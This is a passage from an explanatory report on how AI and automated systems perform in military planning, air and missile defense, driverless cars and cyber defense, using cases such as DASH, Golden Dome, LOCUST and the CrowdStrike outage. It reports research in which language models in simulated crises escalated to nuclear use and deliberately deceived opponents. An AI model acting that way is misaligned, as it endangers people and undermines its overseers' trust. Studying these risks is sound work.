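The US Air Force has tested how well AI tools use the facts of a military situation in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Companies and a military software team build planning tools in a few weeks, and the Air Force compares the tools' output with the work of human staff.

In DASH 2, a test held in the summer of 2025, human staff and AI tools chose weapons and aircraft to strike a set of targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that the staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as fast per plan.

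The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools were as accurate as the human teams, but Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Both can be true if the humans made about as many mistakes. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Department of War said a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

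Speed makes subtle errors harder to catch. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of those 300 would be faulty. A planner who spent ten seconds checking each solution to one problem would need 50 minutes, longer than the human staff took to write several plans. Commanders would therefore need the tool to rank its plans well, or a separate program to check them, and either could miss the errors the tool made in planning.

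AI did much better in DASH 3, held in September 2025. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems that mixed air, sea, space and cyber operations, including some they rarely practiced, such as investigating an unexplained signal or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were workable, and that the tools could produce plans in under a minute. The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were workable.

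That is strong evidence that a prepared AI tool can combine many unfamiliar facts faster and more accurately than people under pressure. It is weaker evidence about unforeseen cases, partly because of how the Air Force set up the comparison. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives the details:

- The 97 percent figure comes from the best of several competing tools, so it compares the top machine with typical people.
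- Humans and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the winning company had standardized the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts into a form its software could use.
- The scenario took the humans outside their normal training on purpose. One was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing such plans is one step out of 13 in producing an order that a force can carry out.

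Claude's example of an error in DASH 2 involved weather, and Henley reports that the DASH simulations could not fully include it. The DASH 3 staff instead announced its effects, such as a closed airfield, by hand. A tool that still chose the wrong sensor for fog might therefore have scored 97 percent.

The briefing also contained most of what a planner needed. A tool that can retrieve any page would have helped the crew at the hypothetical port only if the overdue jet had been mentioned on one of them.

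### Finding the missing fact in medicine

Medicine offers a better test of whether AI can seek out a fact it hasn't been given. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests one at a time and debate the diagnosis, weighing the cost of each further test. A crew under attack faces a similar choice when it decides whether to take a few more seconds to check another radar.

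MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians with textbooks and internet search were right in 36 percent of cases, and those without in 22 percent. MAI-DxO also did better on more ordinary emergency cases, by 80 percent to 47 percent. That makes it less likely that its advantage on the hard cases came merely from guessing rare diseases more often, which could help because hard published cases often involve them.

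Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the doctors were generalists working alone, although hospitals normally send such hard cases to specialists or teams. He adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying language models, with a further gain from the way Microsoft organized them. This gives reason to hope that general progress in AI will carry over to specialized work.

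Air defense would be a harder setting in at least two ways. A published medical case has a known diagnosis, and the right question will usually uncover the finding that leads to it, but the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado might have asked the right question and got no answer. An enemy also has every reason to mislead the defenders about where to look, whereas patients don't arrange their symptoms to mislead a doctor.

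### Choosing a safe action in a simulated crisis

A system may have all the facts and still act dangerously. Since 2024, researchers have studied this by asking language models to make decisions in simulated international crises.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the best-known studies in 2024, using five publicly available models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight copies of a model each played a country through a 14-day crisis. Every simulated day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a war. The game began with either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All the models escalated early, built up arms and were prone to sudden jumps in escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The researchers found no pattern they could have used to predict when a jump would come.

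Later tests found large differences between models. *Managing Escalation* also describes one of these tests, in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models in that test were most aggressive when they played the United States.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises lasting more than 300 turns in total. Although the models were sophisticated enough to reason about their opponents' beliefs and deliberately deceive them, all three readily crossed nuclear thresholds. Their makers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

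These results don't show whether a language model would fire too readily at a real contact. The models were playing heads of state over simulated days or weeks, and they may have treated the exercise as a game to win, as some human players would. Their rate of escalation also has to be compared with that of humans before anyone can call it worse. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), they found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario."

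For a defense, that sensitivity may matter more than the aggression. A commander can raise the threshold of a system that is always too ready to fire, but no single threshold will correct a system whose decisions shift with irrelevant details. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tests whether the language of the prompt can make a model more cautious, on the theory that Japanese text, for example, may carry different associations with nuclear weapons. More caution would be welcome, but if changing the language can produce it, the decision whether to launch depends partly on something other than the facts of the crisis.

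Some trials have moved closer to engagement decisions. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes a later DASH in which the organizers changed the rules of engagement during the exercise and crews used AI tools to keep up. She gives no figures for how well the crews or the tools applied the new rules.

A direct test for air defense would give a model its orders, the sensor data and an unusual contact, such as the silent jet at the port. It would score separately whether the model identified the contact as unusual, whether it requested the flight schedule or data from another radar, and whether it chose an action in time. Every friendly case would need a matching hostile case in which a real missile produced the same track; otherwise, a model that always held fire would get a perfect score. The testers could also reword each case without changing its facts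 and count how often the decision changed.

### Driverless cars and the closed freeway

Driverless cars already make quick, life-or-death decisions in open-ended surroundings. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports company figures showing that Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, across more than 270 million miles through June 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the American road safety institute IIHS, supports the general result. It found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that people would typically report to the police.

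On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. State regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries.

Waymo already knew about the problem with closed freeways by then, because similar incidents in May had led it to pause its freeway rides. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars over software that could let them enter a closed construction zone and keep driving, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars continued to enter closed roads. Fixing the known examples did not remove the weakness, as with KataGo's loops.

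The crash figures could not have revealed this problem, because they omit cars that drive through a closure without hitting anything. The public record of the 2003 war similarly has no count of the mislabeled jets that crews spared. Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions about the current version.

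A Waymo car that can't interpret a situation can usually stop and get help from remote staff, though stopping isn't always safe. The head of the US road safety regulator wrote in July that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters and had failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A missile battery that holds fire when it can't identify an object takes a much bigger risk, because the object continues to approach.

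### What a test can show about cases nobody thought to test

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI is progressing rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and that there is a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. Their evidence comes from AI research, where most tests of whether AI can automate the work use tasks with checkable results. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research instead, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

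Developers can train AI to make firing decisions in a simulator, where every contact has a known identity. They can generate millions of cases, check each answer and train on the results, so there is good reason to expect AI to become excellent at the cases the simulator contains. They can't train it or check its answers on cases nobody foresaw, because those cases aren't in the simulator.

Testers can narrow this gap by keeping their cases secret from the developers, who then have to prepare for situations that somebody else has chosen, as the cyber-defense agents did with new networks. A secret test still covers only what the testers have imagined, but an attacking program can find weaknesses that nobody has thought of. One such program found KataGo's weakness involving loops, although professional players and programmers had studied KataGo for years. If an attacking program finds nothing,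 the search may just have been too short. KataGo's retrained versions beat every attacker they had trained against and then lost to new ones.

A record of past surprises can at least give an idea of how many more to expect. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, which he credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new type ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

The chance that the next case will be of a new type is about *N*₁/*N*, where *N* is the number of cases so far and *N*₁ is the number of types that have turned up exactly once. Suppose a defense has logged 40,000 contacts and engineers have sorted them all by type. If 20 types occurred only once, the chance that the next contact will be of a new type is about one in 2,000. If every unusual type has already turned up several times, the chance is much lower.

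The estimate measures only how often a new type of contact is likely to appear, not whether the system would handle it correctly. It also requires a complete log, including contacts nobody fired at. Most importantly, it depends on future contacts coming from the same mix as past ones. An enemy looking for gaps in the defense will produce new types faster than an estimate based on the log would predict.

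## AI in working defenses against missiles, drones and cyberattacks

Armed forces and companies already use AI in defenses against real attackers, who can do things no simulator includes. The record of these defenses ought to be the best evidence of how AI copes with unforeseen cases, but it is hard to interpret because officials and manufacturers seldom say which part of a system uses AI. The label "automatic" does not show whether a system uses AI. The Phalanx gun that hit USS Missouri in 1991 could fire by itself on fixed criteria, while some systems that rely heavily on machine learning only suggest a target to a person.

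| System | What the software does | Who can stop it | Errors made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx ship's gun | Detects, classifies and, in automatic mode, fires | The ship's crew | Single accidents, no rate |
| Iron Dome, Israel | Detects rockets, predicts where they will land, and recommends or starts an interception | The battery's crew | Single accidents, no rate of wrong shots |
| Sky Sentinel gun turret, Ukraine | Detects, tracks, aims and fires, according to its developers | A supervising soldier | None |
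| Merops interceptor drone | Steers itself to the target at the end of its flight | The pilot, while the radio link lasts | None |
| LOCUST anti-drone laser | Tracks the target and can veto a shot | The operator, who has to press the fire button | Two wrong targets in 2026, no rate |
| Golden Dome, planned US defense | Combines sensor data and matches weapons to threats | Depends on how much automation commanders select | Not yet in operation |

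### Guns, interceptors and turrets in use

Ships keep automatic guns because the last seconds of an attack leave the crew little time to act. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down, American officials told CNN. A missile flying at 270 meters a second covers a mile in about six seconds.

Iron Dome, Israel's defense against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Software can do this with ordinary ballistics and no machine learning, and the task suits a fixed rule. But on March 25, 2018, the system launched about 20 interceptors when there were no rockets. The Israeli military said the system had reacted to machine-gun fire from Gaza because it was highly sensitive. In May 2021, Iron Dome also shot down an Israeli army drone.

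Israel's defense ministry reported that its defenses had stopped 86 percent of Iran's ballistic missiles in June 2025. That figure measures how often interceptors hit their targets and does not count any shots fired at friendly aircraft.

Ukraine has given AI a larger role because Russia can send hundreds of cheap drones in a night and Ukraine can't afford to fire an expensive missile at each. In May 2025, United24, the Ukrainian government's fundraising platform, presented Sky Sentinel, a machine-gun turret that aims itself. Its developers, who were raising money to build more turrets, said it needed almost no human help and that a prototype had shot down four Shahed attack drones. They didn't say how many other things the prototype had aimed at.

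Interceptor drones chase an attacking drone and destroy it by ramming it or exploding nearby. A pilot usually steers by video, but on some models, such as the American Merops, software can guide the last part of the flight even if the enemy jams the radio link. At 300 kilometers an hour, the last kilometer takes 12 seconds. Jamming that stops the pilot from steering also stops him from calling the interceptor off, so he can no longer correct a wrong choice of target. Few friendly aircraft look like a Shahed attack drone or fly where Shaheds do, which reduces the danger to them.

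### The plans for Golden Dome

Golden Dome is meant to defend the whole United States against missiles, using interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit. General Guetlein, who directs the program, put its cost at about $185 billion through 2035 in his Senate testimony, *Statement on Fiscal Year 2027 Missile Defense Activities* (2026). The testimony discussed enemy decoys, costs and contracts but did not mention AI or who would authorize a shot.

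At a conference in August, he said the program uses AI primarily to combine data from military, commercial and some allied sensors, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). He said the system also needs AI to pick the best weapon for each threat, control the shot and check the result. Cost is another reason to automate. Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, called affordability the program's "real challenge", and Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) reported that AI development is a key part of her office's answer.

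Picking the best weapon for each threat is a well-defined problem. Let *V*ᵢ be the damage that missile *i* would do, and *p*ᵢⱼ the chance that interceptor *j* would destroy it. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the defense fires *j* at *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, the software has to find the assignment with the lowest expected damage:

expected damage = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ)

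With 20 missiles and 20 interceptors, each of which could go to any missile, there are 20²⁰ possible assignments, or about 10²⁶. No staff could compare them in time, but a computer can quickly find a good one, and anyone can check the expected damage afterward. However, the software treats every object on the target list as a missile, so if a friendly jet gets onto the list, the software will assign interceptors to it too.

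Guetlein wants commanders to be able to set the level of automation, "from none to fully automated", and raise it as a fight speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) report in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that he said in September the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime. They support the program, but they ask who will decide that the threat has grown enough to raise the level of automation, and what happens if an enemy has learned what makes commanders raise it.

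The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 lost track of which mode his batteries were in, even though the system had only two. Commanders would also turn up the automation at the height of an attack, when friendly jets are most likely to change their plans. Friendly jets had changed their plans on the night USS Gettysburg fired at two of them.

The case for automatic fire is strongest when an orbiting interceptor has to hit a missile whose engines are still burning. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and an interceptor has to pass within range during that time. The Space Force also plans to use these interceptors against missiles that are coasting or gliding, which may leave more time to decide. Friendly aircraft are much less of a concern during a launch, because no jet flies like a rocket leaving the atmosphere. Rockets carrying satellites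 would be the harmless objects most likely to be mistaken for missiles, but governments and companies usually announce those launches in advance. A list of these announcements would identify most of the rockets, but it probably wouldn't resolve the example Gopalaswamy and Dant give, a track that could be either a launch or debris.

They also complain that the government has bought sensors and interceptors but not the rules connecting them, or a test of those rules. That seems too harsh, since Guetlein's testimony describes a group of companies working on command and control, and DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large tests were meant to check software and the links between sensors and weapons. But software can pass a target's position perfectly from a radar to a launcher and still have the wrong target, such as a friendly aircraft,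 and the officials' description of the tests did not mention friendly aircraft.

Defense contractors describe the human role in different ways. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* (2026) presents AI as a "decision-support tool" for operators facing too much information. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, which has since won work on the orbital interceptors, told Defense One (2025) that he wants to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so that they supervise the firing rather than take an active part in each shot. Officials at the event where Wald spoke gave no details of what AI-enabled fire control would mean in practice.

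Major General Frank Lozano, then in charge of the Army's missile programs, said the Army would first define what its operators do at each terminal and then the data they use, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). Hawley faulted Patriot's designers for skipping this step. A list of tasks at a terminal could still leave out the most valuable thing an operator does, such as remembering that a jet is overdue, because it happens rarely and doesn't involve pressing a button.

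### Birds, balloons and friendly drones

Small drones are much harder to identify than missiles. A small drone reflects about as much radar energy as a large bird and often flies at a similar speed. One way to tell a drone from a bird is to look for spinning rotors. An object moving toward a radar at speed *v* shifts the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/λ, where λ is the wavelength. At a three-centimeter wavelength, a rotor tip moving at 75 meters a second shifts it by 5,000 cycles a second, while the body of a bird flying at 15 meters a second shifts it by 1,000. Each blade moves toward the radar and away again many times a second, which produces a regular flutter in the echo that a classifier can learn to recognize. But small plastic blades return very weak echoes, so the flutter disappears at long range, and a drone gliding with its motor off produces none.

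A balloon has no rotors either. It drifts with the wind, which should distinguish it from a drone, but the operator may not know the wind at that height, and a slow drone may be flying the same way. The metal coating on a Mylar party balloon also reflects radar well.

Birds are so common that even an accurate drone classifier will raise many false alarms. Suppose a site sees 2,000 birds and ten drones in a day, and its software labels 99 percent of each correctly. It will report about 30 drones, and about 20 of them will be birds.

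Designers can filter out slow or small objects, but a filter also hides real intruders. NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches the continent's airspace, left up to 98 percent of its raw radar data out of routine analysis in 2021. After a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in early 2023, NORAD adjusted its radars to show smaller and slower objects. Within days, fighter pilots shot down three more objects, which President Biden said were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The pilots could not identify the objects, even with their own eyes and sensors as well as the radar.

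Even a classifier that never confused drones with birds could not tell friendly drones from enemy ones, because many small friendly drones carry no IFF transponder. On January 28, 2024, an attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, and the defenders fired no interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant treat this as a failure to tell friend from enemy, because the drone arrived as a friendly one was returning. The timing alone does not prove that the crew confused the two, and the attacker may have flown too low for them to see in time.

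### The two wrong targets in Texas

In February 2026, American personnel near the Mexican border fired a laser called LOCUST at a party balloon and then at a U.S. government drone. LOCUST burns through a drone by holding a beam on it. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

In the first incident, officers of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a laser borrowed from the Pentagon against an object near El Paso that turned out to be Mylar balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Other reports conflict on who fired the laser and whether it hit anything. An official quoted in Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after suspecting drone* said the military fired, while sources told Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace*, that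 CBP controlled the laser. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) stated that the firing hit nothing. Most accounts agree that CBP fired and hit at least one balloon.

The government's first explanation was wrong, as it was after the loss of Iran Air Flight 655. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, had closed the airspace around El Paso because nobody had coordinated the laser's use with the agency. The transportation secretary blamed a drone from a Mexican drug cartel and said, "The threat has been neutralized." NPR's report, carried by Michigan Public (2026), cited an official who said the object appeared to have been a balloon.

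On February 25, soldiers used the same type of laser to shoot down a small CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. DefenseScoop reported that CBP had launched the drone without telling the military task force on the border. The Defense Department did not realize whose drone it was, according to people familiar with the incident cited in SupplyChainBrain's *Pentagon Laser Downs Customs Border Patrol Drone in Texas*. The agencies' joint statement called it a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. The soldiers appear to have used procedural identification, judging the drone by where it was.

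In both cases a person had to press the fire button, but it is less clear who or what identified the target. At Fort Hancock, the object was a drone, so a software label of "drone" would have been correct. The mistake was about who owned it, and the people who knew were at CBP. At El Paso, the official who spoke to Fox News said the military had assessed the balloon as a possible foreign drone. Someone may have misjudged a camera picture or accepted a wrong label from the software. People made the final mistake, but the software may have made an earlier one, since none of the public accounts includes its label.

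The incidents also don't show that an AI would have done better. A program with the same sensor data could not have identified the second drone as CBP's. Either a program or a soldier could have identified it from a shared list of planned drone flights, much as the gunnery officer on Yugiri could have relied on a report from the A-6's crew.

### What the laser's safety checks are for

LOCUST does have software that can prevent it from firing. In AeroVironment's *Can a Laser Weapon Operate Safely in Civilian Airspace?* (2026), an engineer at the company, which makes the laser, describes automatic checks that run each time the operator presses the button. The checks test whether the beam would enter a forbidden zone, whether the laser is properly locked onto the target, and whether its parts are working. Any failed check stops the laser, and the wider command system can also block a shot if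 protected aircraft are nearby.

This power can only prevent shots, which is the limited kind that the arithmetic on the 2003 war supported giving a new judge. But none of the checks on the company's list tests whether the target is hostile, so a balloon in open sky or an unannounced government drone would pass them all.

Officials tested the checks at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico in March. They flew aircraft behind simulated targets, and the laser did not fire when it detected the aircraft's signals. At one point it shut itself off, and the testers didn't know why until they found that it had detected an airliner approaching Albuquerque, miles away. They also fired the laser at part of an old Boeing 767 to see what damage it would do. In April the FAA (2026) concluded that the laser does not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". That conclusion does not answer the question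 raised by the balloon and the CBP drone.

The shutdown near Albuquerque did no harm because it happened on a test range. In an attack, an unnecessary shutdown could let a drone through, and an enemy might trigger the shutdown deliberately. Airliners broadcast their positions without encryption, so an attacker could try to fake an airliner's signal to keep the laser from firing. The command system would need another source, such as radar, to check that the airliner existed.

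AeroVironment's engineer also writes that the LOCUST team has engaged over a thousand drone targets in four years "without incident". If a thousand independent shots included no wrong ones, the true rate of wrong shots would probably be below three in 1,000. But the company counts drones engaged at its own tests and exercises, where the operators generally know that a drone is coming. Unless those tests also include harmless objects such as balloons, they can't show how often a crew would mistake one for a drone. AeroVironment's *AV unveils LOCUST X3 third generation modular directed energy weapon system* (2026) advertises a newer version with AI-enabled detection, tracking and "engagement automation". If that automation takes over some of the operator's work, tests with harmless objects will matter more.

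By September, military officials had reported that the laser shot down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity in the Rio Grande Valley had dropped by about 75 percent (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, 2026). The smugglers may have been deterred, or they may have moved elsewhere for a while. The count of 11 leaves out the birds, balloons and friendly drones that operators examined and did not fire at, so it doesn't show how well they identified targets. Holding fire on all of 5,000 harmless objects would show that they did this very well, while holding fire on all of five would show almost nothing about their skill.

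The government has released little that would help anyone find out. It withheld the text of the safety agreement. Senator Duckworth (2026), who asked three inspectors general to investigate the Texas incidents, wrote that the administration had called the incidents classified. Secrecy does serve a purpose, because a smuggler who knew how the software distinguishes drones from balloons could disguise a drone, but publishing only the number of harmless objects spared would reveal much less.

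### Isolating, blocking and patching computers

Defenders of computer networks also automate because attacks are fast. CrowdStrike, a large security company, reported that criminals who broke into one computer in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. Security software can respond in several ways:

- Isolation cuts a computer off from the network, except for a link to the security team, who can reconnect it.
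- Blocking stops a program, removes a file or locks an account.
- Patching changes a program's code to remove a weakness. A bad patch can break something that worked before.

For years, security software acted on fixed rules and scores from trained classifiers. Security companies now also sell AI agents that investigate an alert as a junior analyst would, by collecting records from other machines and deciding whether the attack is real. Depending on the customer's settings, an agent either recommends isolating a computer or isolates it itself. Agents can also write patches. In the final of a US government contest in 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them.

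CrowdStrike, unlike most makers of air defenses, has published an accuracy figure for this kind of judgment. It said in 2025 that its AI agreed with its expert analysts on more than 98 percent of the alerts it sorted. At that rate, a customer with 10,000 alerts a day could still have almost 200 disagreements a day. The comparison also can't reveal an attack that fooled both the AI and the analysts, which is most likely when the method of attack is new.

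Mistakes in cyber defense usually do less harm than mistakes in air defense, so it makes sense to let software act on weaker evidence. The earlier rule for firing, *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*), also applies to isolating a computer from the network. Suppose that wrongly isolating an office laptop costs $100 in lost work, and missing a real attack costs $50,000. The software should isolate the laptop if the chance of an attack is above 0.2 percent. If the computer runs a hospital's medication orders and wrongly isolating it costs $20,000, the threshold rises to 29 percent. An AI agent therefore needs information about what a computer is used for, which may not be in any of the security records it receives.

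When a mistake is easy to undo, a person can check the software's decisions after it has acted, so even a slow human supervisor is useful. If security software wrongly disconnects a laptop, its owner can wait an hour for someone to reconnect it, but a Patriot crew has only seconds to abort an interceptor. A laser falls between the two. Its beam must stay on a drone for seconds to do damage, and the operator can switch it off at once, but the drone can't be recovered once it is destroyed.

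That advantage shrinks when the same mistake affects many computers at once. A technician can reconnect one laptop in a few minutes, but a faulty rule that isolated 10,000 computers would keep a team busy for days, especially if it also cut off the computers the team uses to reconnect the others.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The company's root-cause analysis, published on August 6, traced the failure to a mismatch of one item.

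The software, called Falcon, runs deep inside Windows and watches for suspicious behavior. CrowdStrike frequently sends it new detection criteria in small files, so that it can recognize new attacks without a new version of the program. The failure developed as follows:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The definition listed 21 pieces of information to compare, but the code that supplied them provided only 20.
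2. Tests did not reveal the mismatch, because the test criteria accepted anything at all in the 21st place. The program never had to look at it.
3. Files sent to customers in March and April also accepted anything there, and they worked.
4. On July 19, a new file contained a criterion that required a particular value in the 21st place. A checking program approved the file because it, too, assumed that there would be 21 values.
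5. Falcon tried to read the missing value, reached into memory beyond the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many computers crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction, so people had to go to them and delete the file by hand. About ten days later, the company reported that some 99 percent of installations of the affected type were back online. Unlike a wrongly isolated computer, the crashing computers had lost their link to the security team.

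The crash happened when Falcon read past the end of a list, before there was anything to judge, so better judgment about threats would not have helped. Falcon had not mistaken a harmless program for an attack, and no AI had made a bad decision. A simple check that the list had 21 items would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike later added one. AI might have helped earlier, in testing, because automated tools are good at finding this familiar type of flaw.

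The failure resembles the one at Dhahran. Patriot's clock error was harmless as long as crews restarted their batteries every few hours, and Falcon's missing value caused no trouble until a criterion used it. In both cases, months or years of normal operation had tested the system only under conditions in which the flaw did not matter.

The corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran too late, ten days after its release and one day after the Scud hit. CrowdStrike's faulty file spread too quickly, reaching millions of computers within 78 minutes. CrowdStrike has since begun to send such files to small groups of computers first. If the July file had first gone to only 1 percent of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before anyone stopped it. However, the other 99 percent wait longer for protection against a new attack under this approach. An air defense that changes its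 criteria or retrains its AI during a war will face the same choice between updating every battery quickly and starting with a few. A battery also may not encounter the case that exposes a flaw until an enemy missile or a friendly jet is already approaching.

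## What was changed after the failures, and whether it helped

After most of these accidents, someone changed the equipment, the orders or the training. Investigators can treat each change as a rough experiment and compare the records before and after it. But mistaken shots are so rare that a clean record afterward is weak evidence that the change worked. If a fleet shoots down one friendly aircraft every two years on average, and such losses are independent, it has a 61 percent chance of getting through any given year without one, even if nobody changes anything. The fleet would need about six clean years before luck became an unlikely explanation.

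A reform can also replace missed threats with false alarms, or the reverse. For example, commanders revised the rules of engagement after the attack on USS Stark, and the new rules made a false alarm like the one aboard Vincennes more likely. Any evaluation of a reform therefore has to consider the threats it lets through as well as the friendly aircraft it spares.

### Taking the decision away from Patriot batteries

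The quickest reform followed the loss of the F/A-18 in April 2003. Keeping launchers on standby had not prevented it, because the order to bring them to ready had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley reports that the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in wartime, then required batteries to get its specific permission for every engagement, even in self-defense.

Requiring batteries to get permission from headquarters before firing made friendly pilots safer, because a headquarters usually knows more than a battery about which jets are flying home. Under this rule, the isolated crew that shot down the Tornado would have had to ask first, and could not have fired if the call had failed.

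The same rule could be very dangerous against ballistic missiles. In the earlier example of a missile with a range of 300 kilometers, the defense had 27 seconds to launch an interceptor after detecting the missile. If the software and the crew used ten of those seconds, headquarters would have 17 to take the call, look at the track and answer. Hawley writes that there is often too little time for this, and that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how many the order would have let through.

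If the order had been in force from the first day, it might have saved all three airmen. Patriots engaged nine missiles in that war. By a rough calculation, using the 2.8 deaths per missile assumed earlier, the order would have caused more deaths than it prevented if permission had come too late for more than about one missile in eight.

It isn't clear how long or how widely the restriction applied. Riggs's sources told him that one battery had authority to fire on its own the day after the F/A-18 was lost, so the order may have taken time to reach everyone. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine of the same year, however, commanders normally delegate decisions about ballistic missiles to the firing units. Perhaps practice differed between regions, or commanders delegated less than the doctrine allowed.

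### Training for the last accident

For a more lasting change, the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft, repairs to Mode 4 and better links between air defenses.

The board expected Patriot crews in future wars to face the harder task of fighting missiles and aircraft at the same time. That makes operators who can tell the two apart more important, but leaves them less time for each decision. Hawley warns of crews who supervise too closely and don't give the machine the freedom it needs in a mass attack. The board also had hopes for MEADS, a planned successor with better connections and three radars per battery that together would cover every direction. The Army never completed the move to MEADS, which was planned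 for around 2015.

According to Hawley, the Army made real changes. The most important may have been accepting that the system could be wrong. The Army also added more oversight of decisions to fire, put cases like those of 2003 into the training, and taught operators to query the system to confirm or reject a label. If Riggs's account of the F/A-18 is right, an operator in the habit of checking labels might have opened the tab that showed the target's speed.

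But the courses did not become much longer. The new lessons were mostly added to the old ones, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In operational tests of later software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when a test departed from its script and the crew faced a situation they had not seen or trained for.

Hawley's account is some of the most relevant evidence on unforeseen cases. The Army had taught crews about the failures it knew of, much as an engineer adds exceptions to a rule, and the crews still had trouble with others. Hawley gives no counts, so the errors may have become less frequent. His account is also almost ten years old. The loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026 would be newer evidence if a Patriot shot them down, but that is still disputed.

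Hawley recommends training with "tough cases" that stretch an operator's understanding of the system, though he warns that simulators often fail to prepare people for extreme situations. Trainers would also have to choose the surprises carefully. If every strange contact in training turns out to be a friendly jet, crews will learn to hold fire on strange contacts and will let through a missile on an odd path.

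Hawley compares Patriot units with what the researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and the deck crews of aircraft carriers. People in these organizations stay wary and look for small errors before they grow. Hawley did not think Patriot units met this standard. Even when one team meets it, the teams it works with may not. USS Gettysburg, for example, fired at jets that were about to land on a carrier, where the deck crew is the kind of team Weick and Sutcliffe describe.

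### Repairs to Aegis after the Gettysburg inquiry

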